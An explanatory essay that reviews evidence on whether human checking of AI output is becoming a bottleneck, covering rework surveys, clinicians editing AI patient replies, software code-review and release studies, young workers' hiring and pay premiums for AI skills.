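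Software companies have published estimates of the time workers spend fixing AI output. In a Zapier survey of more than 1,100 American AI users, 58% said they spent at least three hours a week revising or redoing AI output, according to Tech Newsday's *Survey shows workers spend up to 4.5 hours a week* (2026). Workday's *Stop Chasing AI Speed—Fix the Rework First* claims that rework uses up about 37% of the time AI saves, which would still leave most of the saving. People Matters' *Around 50% say 'fixing' AI outputs takes as long* reports a third survey, of 1,000 American AI users, in which around half said that fixing AI output takes as long as doing the task by hand.

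These answers depend on people's own impressions of their time, and they don't separate checking from correcting. For example, someone who spends 20 minutes confirming that a draft is sound has done no correcting.

For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), researchers at Dartmouth interviewed 11 clinicians and reviewed 100 patient messages to list what a good reply contains. They analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors, and compared AI replies with what clinicians had written. The AI replies were often too long, failed to ask follow-up questions, or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. When a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug asked about constant nausea, the AI suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medicine. A doctor replaced this with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

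According to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, doctors may spend longer editing such drafts than they would need to write a reply. But the researchers measured how much text a doctor would change, and have left the time it takes to future work. The two are related roughly as follows:

time saved = writing time × (1 − share rewritten) − time to read and check the draft

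Suppose a reply takes four minutes to write. A doctor who rewrites 75% of the draft saves time only if reading and checking it takes less than one minute. If the doctor rewrites 30%, reading and checking must take less than 2.8 minutes. Tim Burdick, a family doctor on the research team, guesses that drafts bring a substantial benefit only when doctors edit less than 30% of the text. He says colleagues tell him that drafts save them about 25% of their time on shorter messages. Some of that saving could come from not checking the drafts. In Biro and colleagues' simulation, more than a third of doctors sent the faulty drafts unedited.

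There is good evidence that people often correct AI output, but no direct measurement shows that checking takes up a growing share of the working day.

### Does review hold back output?

Software is the easiest place to look for a bottleneck, because developers' tools log each step. When developers finish a change, they submit a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before merging it into the product's code.

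*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double merged pull requests per person within a year, and the company gave them AI tools with no spending limit. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 in early 2025. The company attributed about 90% of them to AI.

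Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The table applies the study's approximate review rates to this growth, starting from 100 pull requests.

| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
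| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, an increase not much larger than the growth in the number of reviewers. They approved most of the additional pull requests without comment or did not review them. Over the same period, the share of pull requests reviewed by an AI checker rose from about 19% to 84%.

Review therefore did little to limit this company's output, because the company stopped requiring it. Review still caused some delay. AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. Among merged changes that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before AI use rose sharply. Total waiting times fell in 2026 mainly because more changes skipped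 this kind of review.

It is unclear whether the company lost anything by reviewing less. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The AI checkers may have done the reviewers' job well, or much of the human review may never have caught many errors. The code could also contain serious defects that no one has found yet. The study by He and colleagues had no records of defects or service failures, so it rules out only a sudden drop in quality.

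Developers who adopted AI produced about 44% more pull requests in projects created since 2022, but only about 12% more in older ones, a gain small enough to be due to chance. Something other than review seems to have limited the gains in older projects. Their code may be harder for AI tools to work with, or the difference may come from the technology they use. The study has no data on customers, so we can't tell whether anyone wanted the additional features. It covered one enthusiastic company with generous budgets, so other firms will probably see smaller increases.

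Review has also loosened in public software projects, though less dramatically. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code.

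Other studies of public projects find that AI-written pull requests merge faster than human ones, the opposite of the delay at He and colleagues' company. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), AI agents' pull requests had a shorter typical merging time in every month. One explanation is that projects merge some of the agents' work without review. Among projects that merge work unreviewed, 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes skipped review, compared with 8% to 14% of people's changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that when people worked with AI, projects closed most of their pull requests without explicit review.

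*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) suggests another explanation: developers may give OpenAI's Codex simpler jobs, which need less review. But reviewers wrote more comments on the work of four of the five agents than on people's work. The comparison by He and colleagues is fairer because it accounts for the size of the change and who submitted it, but it covers only one company.

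The clearest case of human review being the bottleneck comes from security. Some companies pay outsiders to report flaws in their software, so they can't accept the reports unchecked. AI tools now find possible flaws faster than people can verify the reports, and at least one major platform has paused some programmes, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI adoption highlights need for human oversight skills*. The article gives no figures, but the case fits the argument that checking becomes scarce as AI output grows.

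### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examines how much software developers release as well as how much code they write. It follows more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compares them with similar developers active a year earlier. Developers who adopted every kind of AI tool made up to 180% more commits, which are saved sets of changes, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

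A natural explanation is that people couldn't review all the new code. The table shows where the gains shrank for two kinds of tool, 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted them. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, and interactive agents write and edit whole files under a developer's supervision.

| Stage | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
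| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests created | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Much of the gain had disappeared before developers opened a pull request, so formal review by colleagues, which starts only then, can't explain that part of the loss. For autocomplete, about 97% of the drop between commits and releases, measured on a logarithmic scale, came before the pull request. For interactive agents, the figure was about 42%. Some of this earlier loss may still come from checking, because developers read and test the AI's code before they submit it. But they also combine changes, abandon experiments and decide what to build next, and GitHub's records don't show how they divided their time.

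Demirer and colleagues fitted a model to the autocomplete results in which each stage combines material from the stage before with human effort. The best fit has two numbers. A 1% increase in incoming material raises a stage's output by about 0.75%, and the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra material can replace human effort, is about 0.25. With human effort fixed, even unlimited material could raise the next stage's output to no more than

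(1 − 0.75)^(0.25 ÷ (0.25 − 1)) = 1.59 times

its earlier level. That would be a severe bottleneck. But the model assumes that human effort is what limits each stage, so the good fit isn't evidence that it does. A shortage of good ideas could produce the same pattern. The researchers themselves call the exercise suggestive.

Counting releases may also understate what changed. A team that publishes monthly updates will still publish 12 a year if each one contains twice as many features. And the release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which can't publish software directly. Their changes might make releases more frequent or larger, but the study couldn't measure this.

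Demand may also be a limit. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the three app stores where Demirer and colleagues could measure it. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the new apps are poor, perhaps because of too little testing, or whether good ones are hard to find among so many. If people have no time for more apps, faster review would only add more unused ones.

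Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers blame human processes that firms haven't changed since adopting AI. That explanation is reasonable, but review is only one of those processes. The results are much stronger evidence that easily produced code doesn't automatically become useful software than that a shortage of reviewers is the reason.

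### Who gets hired

If firms need people who can judge AI output, they might keep experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found this pattern in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses.

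The 19% gap is measured relative to less exposed occupations, so it isn't the share of exposed jobs that disappeared. If employment in the less exposed occupations grew by 5%, for example, employment in the exposed ones would have fallen by about 15%.

AI may not be the whole cause. Economists at Google attributed the 2025 version of the finding to interest rates, and other critics pointed to the technology industry, according to Fortune (2026). When borrowing is expensive, firms put off hiring, which affects beginners more than people who already have jobs. If the occupations most exposed to AI are concentrated in industries that depend on cheap borrowing, young workers there would have a harder time getting hired even without AI. The timing gives this view some support. American and British studies cited by SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, found that hiring of young people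 in exposed jobs began to weaken in 2022, and ChatGPT was released only in November of that year.

But the original analysis found the decline even after controlling for other economic shocks, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that the gap has widened steadily since August 2025. A single shock in 2022 doesn't easily explain a gap that keeps growing years later. AI probably accounts for some of the gap, but the payroll comparison can't show how much.

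Even if AI caused the entire gap, the gap would be weak evidence that checking is scarce. Firms may keep experienced people because they can catch AI's errors, or because AI can't yet negotiate with a supplier or calm an angry client. Payroll records show a person's job and pay, but not how many hours they spend reviewing drafts. Business Data Solutions' *Brynjolfsson, Chandar & Chen — Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026) reports that the 2025 version also found adjustment in employment rather than wages. If experienced reviewers were becoming scarce, their pay should eventually rise.

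The gap matters more for the future supply of reviewers, because it may be an early sign of the missing junior loop, the loss of on-the-job training that Catalini and colleagues predict.

### Is there a premium for checking?

Job advertisements show rising demand for AI skills. According to *Pay and Beyond* (2025), such skills appeared in 1% to 1.5% of American advertisements before late 2022 and in nearly 3.5% by the end of 2025. Jobs that asked for them offered almost 30% more pay, after adjusting for industry, education, required experience, state and date.

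This premium is for AI skills in general, so it includes people who build AI systems as well as people who check their output. The adjustments listed also don't include occupation. A machine-learning engineer would earn more than an office manager with a similar degree and years of experience, even if nobody paid extra for checking. Older evidence has the same limitation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which workers with AI skills earned more between 2010 and 2019, well before most offices had AI drafts to review.

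Some analysts expect a separate market for checking AI output to develop. Shilpi Handa of the research firm IDC proposes that companies sell independent human validation of AI decisions as a service, and that employers assess an "AI Judgement Quotient", or how well a person judges when to trust AI output. Cyprus Mail's account includes no pay or vacancy figures, so her argument is a forecast rather than evidence that employers already pay for this ability.

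Work rating AI answers, like that of the GlobalLogic contractors, comes closest to a job that consists only of checking, but its pay is also hard to interpret. A doctor who earned $150 an hour for rating medical answers would be receiving no premium if she could earn the same by seeing patients. Measuring a premium would require comparing each rater's pay with what they could earn elsewhere. Published studies don't seem to have done this, or to have isolated a premium for checking in ordinary jobs such as quality assurance.

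Researchers could estimate one by combining payroll records with logs of how people spend their time:

log(pay) = a + b × share of hours spent checking + c × experience + d × other characteristics

The premium for checking is b. If b is 0.1, someone who only checks earns about 10% more than an equally experienced colleague in the same occupation who never checks. If checking is the scarce skill, b should be positive and should rise as a firm produces more AI drafts. If only expertise is scarce, c should rise and b should stay near zero. People who check are often senior, so the comparison would work best in firms that introduced AI in different departments at different times. He and colleagues used this kind of staggered adoption to estimate output but had no data on pay.

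A b of zero could mean that good checking is plentiful or that employers don't know who is good at it. To tell which, the researchers would also need each reviewer's catch rate and false alarm rate on planted errors. If firms that measure these rates pay their best reviewers more, and firms that don't pay all reviewers the same, then checking ability is valuable but most employers can't tell who has it.
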